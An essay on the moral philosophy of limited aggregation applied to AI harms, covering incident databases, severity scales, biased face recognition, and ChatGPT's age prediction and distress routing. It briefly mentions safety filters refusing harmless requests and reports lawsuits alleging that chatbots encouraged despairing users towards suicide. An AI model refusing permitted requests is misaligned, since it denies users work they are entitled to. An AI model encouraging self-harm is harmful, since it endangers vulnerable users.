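# Can many small AI harms outweigh a few grave ones? Limited aggregation applied to AI

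## Claims, adding them up, and the relevance test

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy about conflicts between one person who stands to lose a great deal and many people who each stand to lose less. Its defenders let the smaller losses add up against the larger one only if each smaller loss is serious enough on its own to be compared with it. On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Philosophers have developed the position mostly since the early 1990s, with rescues and health budgets in mind. It also applies to AI, because a single system can affect an enormous number of people. A fault that wastes a few minutes of each user's time can add up to a very large total loss, and the same system may also leave a handful of people dead or ruined. Anyone who designs such a system or writes the rules for it has to decide whether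 the large total can ever outweigh the grave harms to those few.

The basic unit in this literature is the *claim*, a person's moral demand that someone help her or spare her a harm. Her claim is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she would be if it were not met. *Competing claims* are claims that no single available choice can satisfy together, as when two patients need a drug and there is only one dose. If the dose is enough for both patients, their claims don't compete and there is nothing to weigh. This distinction matters once the argument takes real budgets into account.

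### One death against many lesser harms

Philosophers usually introduce the problem of adding up claims with a pair of choices. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Alex Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a manager in a public health system who has the money for only one of two treatments. In the first choice, the manager can either save a young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic. Is there any number of paraplegias so large that the manager should prevent them and let the one patient die? The second choice replaces the paraplegias with mild headaches that last a day. Is there any number of headaches so large that the manager should prevent them instead?

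Many people answer yes to the paraplegia question and no to the headache question. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9% gave that pair of answers. Another 31.2% said no to both, 4.1% said yes to both, and 0.8% said yes to the headaches and no to the paraplegias. This is weak evidence of what people in general think, because the respondents were mostly philosophy students at one university and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people with a prior interest in the topic were overrepresented. Still, only 4.1% gave the utilitarian answer, yes to both, even though many respondents knew what utilitarianism is.

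*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) points out that the popular pair of answers needs defending because it looks inconsistent. If enough paralyses can outweigh a death, why can't enough headaches? Changing either answer would remove the apparent inconsistency, and both changes have serious defenders.

### Adding up everything

*Full aggregation* is the view that claims of any size add up, so that enough minor harms always outweigh a death. Its holders answer yes in both cases. Utilitarians are the familiar example, since they want the largest total of well-being and headaches reduce that total. As Voorhoeve explains, prioritarians (who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off) and standard egalitarians (who care about equality as well as total well-being) reach the same verdict, though they require more headaches. As long as the extra weight on the dying patient is finite,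 some finite number of headaches outweighs the death.

Full aggregation has considerable appeal. On this view, each person's well-being is equally valuable, and relieving a thousand equal pains is a thousand times as important as relieving one. Anyone who thinks the millionth headache counts for less than the first needs to justify that to the person who has it. Full aggregators also don't need to draw a line between harms that count and harms that don't, and nobody has found a line that everyone accepts.

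Full aggregation also commits its holders to less than critics sometimes suppose. Tomlin notes that a person can accept full aggregation about whom to *save* while keeping the usual moral restrictions on what one may *do*. Even if we should spare a vast crowd their headaches rather than save one patient, it does not follow that we may kill someone to cure the headaches, or that the patient must give up his own life for the crowd. A full aggregator can therefore condemn a company that kills people for its customers' convenience. But she cannot say that convenience never adds up to a life when the only issue is whom to help.

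### Adding up nothing

*No aggregation* is the view that the number of people affected never matters, so we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. Its holders answer no in both cases, and think the manager should save the patient with appendicitis even if a whole city is left paralysed.

The best-known argument against counting people is in John Taurek's 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?" Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* describes Taurek's example, in which six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Nearly everyone thinks we should give the drug to the five, but Taurek denies that we are obliged to. If all six were strangers to him, he would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance.

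A set of university lecture notes, *Taurek's Three Arguments*, clearly reconstructs his reasoning. Taurek first supposes that you know and like David, but that he isn't a friend or relative to whom you owe anything. Most people would let you save David instead of the five. But if you had a duty to save the five, merely liking David could hardly cancel it unless liking him created an opposing duty to save him, and it doesn't. Taurek concludes that you never had a duty to save the five. He then argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it without doing wrong. David may also do with a helper what he may do alone, so the helper does no wrong either.

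Taurek's last argument is that when we help people out of benevolence, we take up the point of view of the person we help. David's death is worse for David, and each of the other five deaths is worse for the person who dies, but there is no one for whom all five deaths together are worse. We consider five paintings lost in a fire a worse loss than one because we value paintings as objects, and he thinks it is a mistake to value people that way when we rescue them. He also imagines a crowd of people, each facing some slight pain, who ask one man to accept a terrible pain because theirs add up to an awful sum. Taurek finds the request outrageous.

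The first two arguments look weaker than the third. A permission to favour someone you like might defeat a duty without itself being a duty, in which case the argument from David fails at its first step. And David may be free to drink his own medicine because his own life is at stake, which isn't true of his helper.

Taurek's position is also odder than the rule "satisfy the strongest claim", which Tomlin calls Anti-Aggregation. Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) summarizes Taurek's view of unequal losses. In the example, we can save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. Taurek says that Y could permissibly save his own arm if the choice were his, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. So it cannot be true that we ought to save X's life. On this reasoning, we need not satisfy the strongest claim even when there is only one person on each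 side. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) notes that Taurek also does not adopt a way of thinking he calls "natural", which is to compare people two at a time and choose so that the largest loss to any one person is as small as possible.

Parfit's reply starts from Taurek's premise that we and Y are in the same position. The obvious difference that could give us a duty Y lacks is that the arm is Y's. Many people accept Taurek's other premise, that Y may put his own arm ahead of a stranger's life. Voorhoeve later builds a test of relevance on almost the same permission, but reaches a very different result.

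### Scanlon's transmitter room and Kamm's sore throat

The middle position owes much of its influence to T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon asks us to imagine that Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where fallen equipment has pinned his arm. His hand is crushed, and he keeps getting terrible electric shocks. To free him, someone must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

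Not everyone shares the reaction. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) granted that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might act at once, but thought the case fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. His objection is partly a joke but also a fair point. The choice is between preventing an hour of agony, with no further lasting injury, and preserving something football supporters care about a lot, so the example is less secure than one that compares a death with headaches. Somebody could accept Scanlon's general idea and still think he has misjudged the value of fifteen minutes of a World Cup match.

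Scanlon's verdict fits his moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection to a principle comes from a single individual. Jones can object to a rule that leaves him under the equipment. Each viewer can object only that she would miss fifteen minutes, and no one person bears the viewers' combined loss.

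The same reasoning seems to imply that Scanlon must save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis, since no one facing paralysis has as strong an objection as the person facing death. He wants to avoid this conclusion. In a much-quoted passage, he allows us to consider how many people are affected when the lesser harm is "serious enough to be morally 'relevant'" to the greater one. When it is not, he says we "should always prevent the more serious harm". Tomlin remarks that it is a challenge for Scanlon to fit this into his own framework, and philosophers are still working on the problem. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) offers a rationale for partial aggregation that starts from individuals' objections and aims to make numbers matter "without directly counting the numbers".

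Frances Kamm had already reached a similar view by a different argument in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993). According to her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when much more is at stake for other people. In one of her cases, you can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. A full aggregator picks the second option because of the extra benefit. Kamm thinks the sore throat should make no difference, since it is the wrong sort of thing to decide which of two people dies. Voorhoeve reports that for Kamm even paraplegia is not large enough to be relevant to death in every context.

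### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Scanlon's remark is a paragraph long, and Kamm presents her principle mostly through cases. Later writers argue about Aggregate Relevant Claims, the five-clause version in Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014).

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A person with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete when no choice can satisfy them together.
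3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in relation to the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each claim weighted by its strength.

The first two clauses restate the vocabulary. The third makes the strength of a claim depend on how much a person would gain and how badly off she is, with neither factor taking absolute priority. A fairly comfortable person who is about to lose nearly everything can have a stronger claim than a miserable person who could become slightly less miserable. The worst-off person therefore does not always have the strongest claim, and the view is not a softened version of the rule that we should help the worst off first.

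The fourth clause separates Voorhoeve's view from full aggregation by making a claim's relevance depend on the claims it competes with. If only headaches were at stake, they would all count, but a headache doesn't count against a death. Mann (2026), in the summary of a doctoral thesis that defends the view, likewise explains that we compare claims in pairs, and that a headache claim is so much weaker than a claim to life that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This kind of limited aggregation is usually called the *relevance view*, and the *relevance threshold* is the share of the strongest competing claim that a lesser claim has to reach. Clause four doesn't specify that share. It is also unclear which claim is "the strongest competing claim" when people on one side have losses of different sizes. Tomlin found this problem, and it arises in practice in Robodebt, an Australian scheme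 for recovering welfare debts.

Under the fifth clause the relevant claims add up by strength. A hundred paralyses, once they count, do not count as a hundred deaths.

In the later paper, Voorhoeve considers only decisions under certainty in which a public body acts to relieve naturally arising harms. Much of the harm AI does to people fits neither condition, because somebody built the system and often nobody knows in advance who will suffer from it. The claims then belong to unidentified people, as with wrong answers in AI search. The five clauses can still serve as a starting point, but a firm that causes a harm plausibly owes its victims more than a passing rescuer would, and the clauses don't reflect this.

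### The sympathy test

The threshold needs a justification beyond giving the right answer about headaches. Voorhoeve starts from the idea that there are two legitimate ways to treat people as equals. One is to give equally strong claims equal weight and add them up. The other, which he takes from Thomas Nagel, is to respect the fact that people lead separate lives by comparing each person's claim with each competing claim, one at a time. Looked at impartially, this second method always favours the stronger claim. Voorhoeve wants to keep both methods, so he needs to explain when adding goes too far.

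He finds it by considering each comparison from the position of the person with the weaker claim. Morality lets people be somewhat partial to themselves, so he imagines this person caring about themselves as much as morality permits, and about strangers only as much as it requires. If they would then put their own claim ahead of the stronger claim of a stranger, we can sympathise with their wish to press it, and the claim is relevant. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

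Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and you can prevent only one of these things. Neither of you is to blame, and no one else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but most of us think you may save your legs. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. Now suppose you are about to get a headache instead. You may not let the stranger die to avoid it. There is no real conflict in this case, because everyone, including you, ought to agree that the stranger comes first. Letting the stranger die to prevent many headaches would mean acting on claims that none of the headache sufferers could decently press.

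Taurek and Voorhoeve both hold that a person may save his own limbs rather than a stranger's life. Taurek infers that the rest of us may make the same choice for him, even when there is only one person on each side. Voorhoeve thinks the permission belongs only to the person himself, but that because he has it, his claim counts when we add claims up.

John Halstead calls the arrangement ad hoc. He argues that there are endless ways to combine adding and not adding, and that this one looks attractive because it matches the answers people already gave. Voorhoeve replies that principles and judgments about cases can support each other, and that the sympathy test picks out a difference already present in the one-against-one method. That seems a fair defence against the charge of pure invention, but the test mostly moves the disagreement about the threshold to another question. To know whether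 a lost finger is relevant to a death, we now have to know whether a person may keep his finger and let a stranger die, and people differ about that as well. A strict moralist will say he may not keep his finger, and perhaps not even his legs. Someone with a relaxed view of what we owe to strangers may say he can let the stranger die to avoid quite a small loss. After all, people spend money on comforts that could have gone towards saving a life. If that is permissible for the reason it seems to be, the test counts smaller harms as relevant than Voorhoeve wants.

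Every public health system spends money on minor ailments while some patients die for lack of treatment. Daniel Hausman objects that a defender of relevance must condemn them all. Voorhoeve answers that colds sometimes turn into lung infections, so treating minor illness prevents some grave harm. He adds that taxpayers may be willing to pay more into a system that also treats their small complaints. In that case the two kinds of treatment don't compete, because the extra money covers the minor ones. Where the budget is fixed, he accepts that a defender of relevance must condemn the spending on minor ailments.

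Voorhoeve's example is Oregon in 1990, when officials drew up a priority list for Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. They ranked tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was furious. Voorhoeve thinks we should expect this reaction if most people hold something like his view. He may be right, but people who reject aggregation altogether would have been just as furious, so the case is evidence against full aggregation but gives little reason to prefer one of its rivals over another.

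### What to do, and which outcome is worse

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin defends a similar view about which of two outcomes is worse, rather than whom we ought to help. He says nearly everyone agrees that fifty people having AIDS or quadriplegia would be worse than virtually any number having a slight cold or a sprained finger.

One can hold either view without the other. One can think that a billion headaches are worse than a death and still think that we should help the person facing death first. Or one can hold Temkin's view about outcomes and be a consequentialist about action, who always brings about the better outcome. Tomlin, who draws this distinction, thinks the view about outcomes is much harder to hold. If each of three outcomes is worse than the next in a circle, "worse than" no longer works as we expect a comparison to. A circle in what one ought to choose is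 easier to accept, because what one ought to do may depend on who else needs help. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's view runs into trouble even there. Sexual deepfakes make the circles hard to ignore, because their harms fall between the minor and the fatal. The distinction matters in practice for AI because a regulator who picks a rule has to decide what to do, whereas a panel that ranks AI risks has to judge which outcomes are worse, and that judgment is more open to objection.

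### A ladder with invented numbers

The dispute is easier to follow with invented figures. Suppose a minor claim has a strength of 1, a moderate claim 100, a serious claim 10,000 and a grave claim 1,000,000. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least one hundredth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. Nobody has measured these strengths or knows how to. The philosophers stipulate their figures too. Tomlin supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh a death, while Voorhoeve, in one example, puts the number at a thousand paraplegias.

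A grave claim here is a claim against death. A serious claim is exactly one hundredth as strong, so it just passes the test. One hundred serious claims add up to 1,000,000 and tie with the death, while one hundred and one add up to 1,010,000 and outweigh it. A moderate claim is one ten-thousandth as strong as the grave one. It fails the test, so it has no weight in this choice, and neither do a billion moderate claims together. Full aggregation has no such test, so every claim counts. The table shows how many claims of equal strength it takes to outweigh one grave claim.

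| Lesser claim | Strength | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation (threshold 1/100) | No aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10,000 | 101 | 101 | No number |
| Moderate | 100 | 10,001 | No number | No number |
| Minor | 1 | 1,000,001 | No number | No number |

Full and limited aggregation agree exactly on how many people's serious harms outweigh a death, but they differ greatly on less severe harms. If a product does a moderate harm to a million people, full aggregation adds their claims up to 100,000,000, as much as a hundred deaths, while under limited aggregation those claims do not outweigh even one death.

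The verdicts depend on the threshold. If a claim needs to be only one ten-thousandth as strong as its strongest competitor to be relevant, moderate claims pass, and the limited aggregator agrees with the full aggregator that 10,001 of them outweigh a death. If it needs to be one fiftieth as strong, even serious claims fail, and on this ladder only other grave claims can outweigh a grave one. The limited aggregator would still count deaths against deaths, which Taurek would not, but would otherwise agree with the opponents of aggregation.

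Limited aggregation also has an awkward cutoff. At the original threshold, harms of strength 10,000 to a million people outweigh 9,999 deaths, but harms of strength 9,999 to the same people do not outweigh even one. A defender can say that real harms have no such exact strengths and that the line is blurry. That is probably true, and it makes the view easier to believe but harder to use. Full aggregation has no such cutoff, which is one of the better reasons to hold it.

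### Small, grave and present

Much of what AI systems do to people gives rise to only the weakest claims: a wrong answer to an idle question, a harmless request that a safety filter refuses, an age check that takes two minutes and a photograph. Other harms are as grave as any. A chatbot may encourage a despairing user towards suicide, an automated accusation of fraud may lead to someone losing her home, and a weapon that AI helped to design might one day kill a great many people. The strength of a claim depends on what its holder stands to lose, so someone who dies this year because of a chatbot has as strong a claim as each victim of a future catastrophe. Public argument about AI tends to obscure this by dividing harms into "present harms" and "catastrophic risks", which makes it easy to assume that present harms are the small, numerous ones that a believer in limited aggregation may set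 aside. Limited aggregation may well allow us to disregard the complaint about the age check when a life is at stake, but it gives no reason to discount the suicide or the lost home because it has already happened. Sorting claims therefore has to start with the harms on record and what each victim lost.

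## Sorting recorded AI incidents by what each victim loses

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public lists of AI harms, with help from people who submit reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors record what public sources allege and do not check every claim themselves. An entry can therefore describe a near miss in which nobody lost anything, or an accusation that later turns out to be false.

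Most of the reports are news stories, and the database groups all the stories about one event under one number. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many AI harms go unreported. The undercount is probably largest for small harms, since newspapers report deaths but hardly anyone reports two wasted minutes.

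### Describing a harm and grading it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a scheme for describing AI incidents. Its main division is between tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, and intangible harm, which CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) defines as harm that nobody can directly observe or that has no material effect. The scheme also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. One field in the AI Incident Database version records whether a specific victim is potentially identifiable or only a class of people can be described, which is close to recording whether any particular person has a claim.

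CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. It left severity and spread for future versions, and expected the two together to inform a harm's "aggregated impact". A believer in limited aggregation would want to keep them separate, because whether the number of people harmed matters depends on how severe each person's loss is.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that calls a language model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports and lists the harms. The second rates each harm's severity from that list alone, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports led to mistakes. His scale covered ten kinds of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of this work, now covers thirteen, with five levels for each, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

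The ratings are rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. The tracker's harm page claims that the tool now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article supporting this claim is forthcoming. *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview of the project, still describes the systematic validation study as unfinished.

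Published counts by grade are patchy. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's data of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors accounted for 567 of them, failures and limitations of AI systems for 314, and discrimination and toxic content for 243. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1, only 10 had a rating of 5, and 322 had another rating. A rating of 1 means negligible and includes incidents with no reported financial harm, so a fatal accident can have that rating. The count therefore doesn't show that three quarters of AI incidents did their victims little harm.

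### What the grades add up

MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, adapted the level definitions from CSET's and Mylius's work for an expert survey of AI risks that reuses the scale. These are three of the ten columns in its published version.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
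| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity | $100 billion and above | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

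These definitions mostly measure the size of an event. A machine that paralyses someone for life causes a level 2 harm. A data breach affecting just over a million people is level 4, the same as an accident that kills thousands. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing across kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who ran the survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, admit that it might not, but they told experts to use the highest level that applied whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm. That instruction makes sense only if the levels are roughly comparable.

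Comparing harms of one kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a faulty AI billing system overcharges 30 million customers by three dollars each and nobody gets the money back. The total loss is $90 million, which is level 3. A fraudster then uses a cloned voice to take a retired woman's entire savings of $300,000, which is level 2. On the four-step ladder, each overcharged customer has a minor claim, with a strength of 1, and the woman has a serious claim, with a strength of 10,000. The customers' claims fall far below the relevance threshold, so no number of three-dollar losses outweighs hers.

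A full aggregator could rank the billing error as worse, as the scale does, since 30 million minor claims add up to as much as 3,000 serious ones. But she has her own reason to distrust the dollar total, because she adds up well-being, and taking three dollars from each of 100,000 people does much less damage than taking $300,000 from one person who has nothing else. An opponent of aggregation needs to know only the worst loss any one person suffered. Applying the relevance view requires the most detail, because it depends on how many people lost how much.

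One of the tracker's views shows medium- and high-severity incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than a million people were, in the words of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "either harmed or exposed to risk". Because this view counts both groups together, an incident that kills one person and exposes a million others to danger can look much like one that seriously hurts them all. Giudici and colleagues note that the tracker's ratings apply to the incident, not to the groups it harmed. How to count the harm that one model does to many people is still an open problem, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

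Without data on individual losses, it is easy to draw odd conclusions from the ratings. Giudici and colleagues rank kinds of harm with versions of the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, and environmental harm ranks first. Their index measures how unevenly incidents fall across the five grades, and nearly all environmental incidents have the lowest grade. An earlier version of the tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative had only one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage. Concentration in the lowest grade raises the index as much as concentration in the highest. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity or more victims, but they still suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer attention when people set priorities.

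Singh's unreviewed technical disclosure, *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*, comes closer to limited aggregation. It starts from the worst kind of harm in an incident and adds the others at half weight, up to a cap, so that minor harms cannot add up to a severe one. However, the cap applies only to kinds of harm. Singh then multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the number of people affected or on how far the damage reaches, so trivial losses to many people can still raise the score.

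### Nine kinds of incident on the ladder

Medicine already has a scale for grading what one person loses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports an experiment on whether language models repeat doctors' mistakes. Clinicians used World Health Organization categories (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to grade the harm that each mistaken next step could do to a patient. Severe harm includes outcomes that need life-saving treatment, shorten life expectancy or cause major permanent loss of function. The four categories above "none" roughly match the four steps of the ladder, but the ladder's strengths are invented and don't come from the WHO categories.

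The same approach works for other incidents if one first describes what happened to a single victim. The simplest case is a wrong answer to an idle question, such as a chatbot's mistake about a restaurant's opening hours. Inhumain's *AI Incident Tracker*, an anonymous website, doesn't count that as an incident, though it does count dangerous medical advice that a patient follows. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 found that impersonation for profit, especially fake investment offers, was the largest group of new entries. Giudici and colleagues reproduce two records from 2018, one with a direct physical rating of 2, where the victims were warehouse workers, and one with a rating of 4, where they were an aeroplane's passengers and crew.

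*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) discusses errors in cancer screening and a well-known hospital algorithm that assigned extra care. The algorithm was biased against Black patients because it used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. *AI Frontier Digest*, a news aggregator that gives few details, mentions a woman in North Dakota who spent months in jail after a facial recognition system misidentified her. The account ban and the misread face at a door in the table are generic examples, not particular records. Both would be level 1 on MIT FutureTech's scale if the ban cost its victim less than $10,000 and the door system showed no more than "noticeable bias".

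| Incident | What one person loses | Step | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | A wasted trip | Minor | An urgent reason for the trip |
| A scanner at a door misreads a face, then works on the second try | A few seconds | Minor | Whether a demeaning error counts for more |
| A platform bans an innocent user | Contacts and messages for some weeks | Moderate | A permanent ban, or a user who earns her living there |
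| A warehouse system injures a worker | Health, for a while or for good | Moderate or serious | How bad the injury is |
| A hospital algorithm passes over a patient for extra care | Care that she needs | Serious | How ill she is |
| Scammers take someone's savings | Financial security | Serious | How much she has left |
| Police jail someone for months after a false face match | Liberty, and perhaps a job or home | Serious | The length of detention |
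| A medical system makes an error | Anything from peace of mind to life | Moderate to grave | What the error leads to |
| A system failure kills an aeroplane passenger | Life | Grave | Nothing |

Some of these placements are easy to dispute. The warehouse worker can't be placed from the rating alone, since a 2 covers everything from a moderate injury to a severe one. Account bans are hard to place because they vary in duration. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that a harm's seriousness depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A three-week ban is not the same harm as the permanent loss of a small business's only shopfront, although the same action may cause both.

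Wrongful arrest is a better test of the scales. In MIT FutureTech's column for human and civil rights, level 1 covers at most limited restrictions, while level 2 covers significant to severe restrictions "affecting thousands". Months in jail are a severe restriction on one person, so neither level fits. On the ladder, the woman in North Dakota who spent months in jail has a serious claim, while someone released the same evening probably has a moderate one. If so, it takes 101 of those moderate claims to outweigh hers.

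The ladder also implies that 101 people jailed for months outweigh one death, which not everyone will accept. Voorhoeve's sympathy test asks whether you may avoid months in jail yourself if a stranger will die as a result. Many people would say yes. Someone who says no should place months in jail lower on the ladder, and then no number of such arrests outweighs a death.

### When a small error is also an insult

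Face recognition errors are the hardest to classify. Suppose the scanner at an office entrance fails far more often on Black employees than on their white colleagues. Each failure takes only a few seconds, but the employee has to stand there while a guard checks his pass and everyone else walks in. If only the lost time counts, his claim is minor, and many people would think that ignores how he was treated.

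Diberardino and colleagues take from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg a distinction between *harms*, which set back a person's interests, and *wrongs*, which treat a person unjustly. Most commonly discussed algorithmic harms are also wrongs, so cases that involve only one are easy to overlook. If a company has good reason to lay off an employee its software picks out, he is worse off but has not been treated unjustly. An algorithm that rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group, such as a racial minority, wrongs her, but it may not harm her if she already disliked the company and happily takes a job elsewhere.

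One answer is that a person whose face is misread still has only a minor claim, however insulting the error is. Injustice plays no part in Voorhoeve's account of what makes a claim strong. Defenders of this answer can still say that the company must fix the scanner, because the duty not to treat people unjustly doesn't depend on adding up claims. Diberardino and colleagues similarly argue that developers should not build a system if they can reasonably foresee that it will wrong people. But if a regulator has one team of investigators and must choose between the scanner and a wrongful jailing, on this view the jailing comes first, no matter how many people the scanner misreads.

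The other answer is that being demeaned is itself a serious loss. Diberardino and colleagues cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann's idea of *dignitary harm*, an affront to a person's self-respect. If that lifts the misread face from minor to moderate, its strength is 100, exactly one hundredth that of months in jail, so it now counts against the jailing. In that case 101 misread faces outweigh one such jailing, though they still don't count against a death.

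Anyone who gives this second answer has to explain why the insult strengthens one claim and not the other, since the jailed woman has suffered an injustice too. If injustice moves every claim up a step, the misread face becomes moderate and the jailing becomes grave, so the face is irrelevant again. If injustice instead adds a fixed 200 to every claim, the face has a strength of 201 and the jailing 10,200, so 51 misread faces outweigh the jailing. The result therefore depends on whether injustice multiplies a claim or adds to it, and people who say that wrongs make harms worse rarely specify which they mean.

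Sorting by loss is also difficult because not every wrong is a loss to the person wronged. Diberardino and colleagues think the hospital algorithm wronged even the white patients who received more care because of it, since it treated them unjustly too. They describe this wrong as abstract and unfelt. If every wrong created a claim, those patients would have claims arising from a system that had benefited them. Counting only demeaning wrongs avoids this, but someone then has to judge which errors are demeaning. A failed scan may mean nothing to one person and a great deal to another who has spent years being stopped by security guards.

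The sympathy test supports the first answer when the question is whom to help. Few people would think it permissible to let a stranger spend months in jail to spare themselves one humiliating moment at a door. But the insulted employee may reply that he wants his employer to replace the scanner, not to be given priority over a prisoner. If the employer can replace it without neglecting anyone else, the two claims don't compete.

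This dispute matters less if the threshold is low enough. If a claim needs to be only one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim, a few lost seconds count against months in jail even without the insult, and 10,001 misread faces outweigh one jailing. An airport or a phone maker could misread that many faces in a day. At the original threshold, people who are misread just once count only if the insult is treated as part of their loss. Someone who faces the same scanner every morning may have a stronger claim than a single failure would give them.

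## Chatbot age checks: nuisance for many adults, deaths of a few users

Chatbot companies that guess their users' ages face a harder choice than an employer replacing a faulty door scanner, who spends some money and puts nobody in danger. A setting that mistakes fewer adults for children also lets more children through as adults. A wrong guess is a nuisance for most of the adults, but if the allegations in several lawsuits are right, a few of the children may die for lack of protection.

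### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction model for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its user is usually active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT allows no sexual or romantic role play and shows less graphic violence and less content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age.

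Since August 2026 the restricted version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). An adult placed there by mistake can accept the restrictions or prove her age to Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

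A second system checks for signs of distress rather than age. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it considered more reliable in such cases. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive an alert. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025.

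Lawsuits came before most of these measures. Seven suits in 2025 accused ChatGPT of causing psychological harm (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* mentions several wrongful death suits against OpenAI, one of them over a teenage boy's suicide, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children. Lawsuits are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause, so an age check might not have prevented these deaths. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort its users by age, since it planned an "adult mode" with erotic chat, which it postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

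In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which works out to over a million people a week. The figure includes both adults and minors, and it doesn't measure how many of them later harmed themselves or whether ChatGPT made things better or worse.

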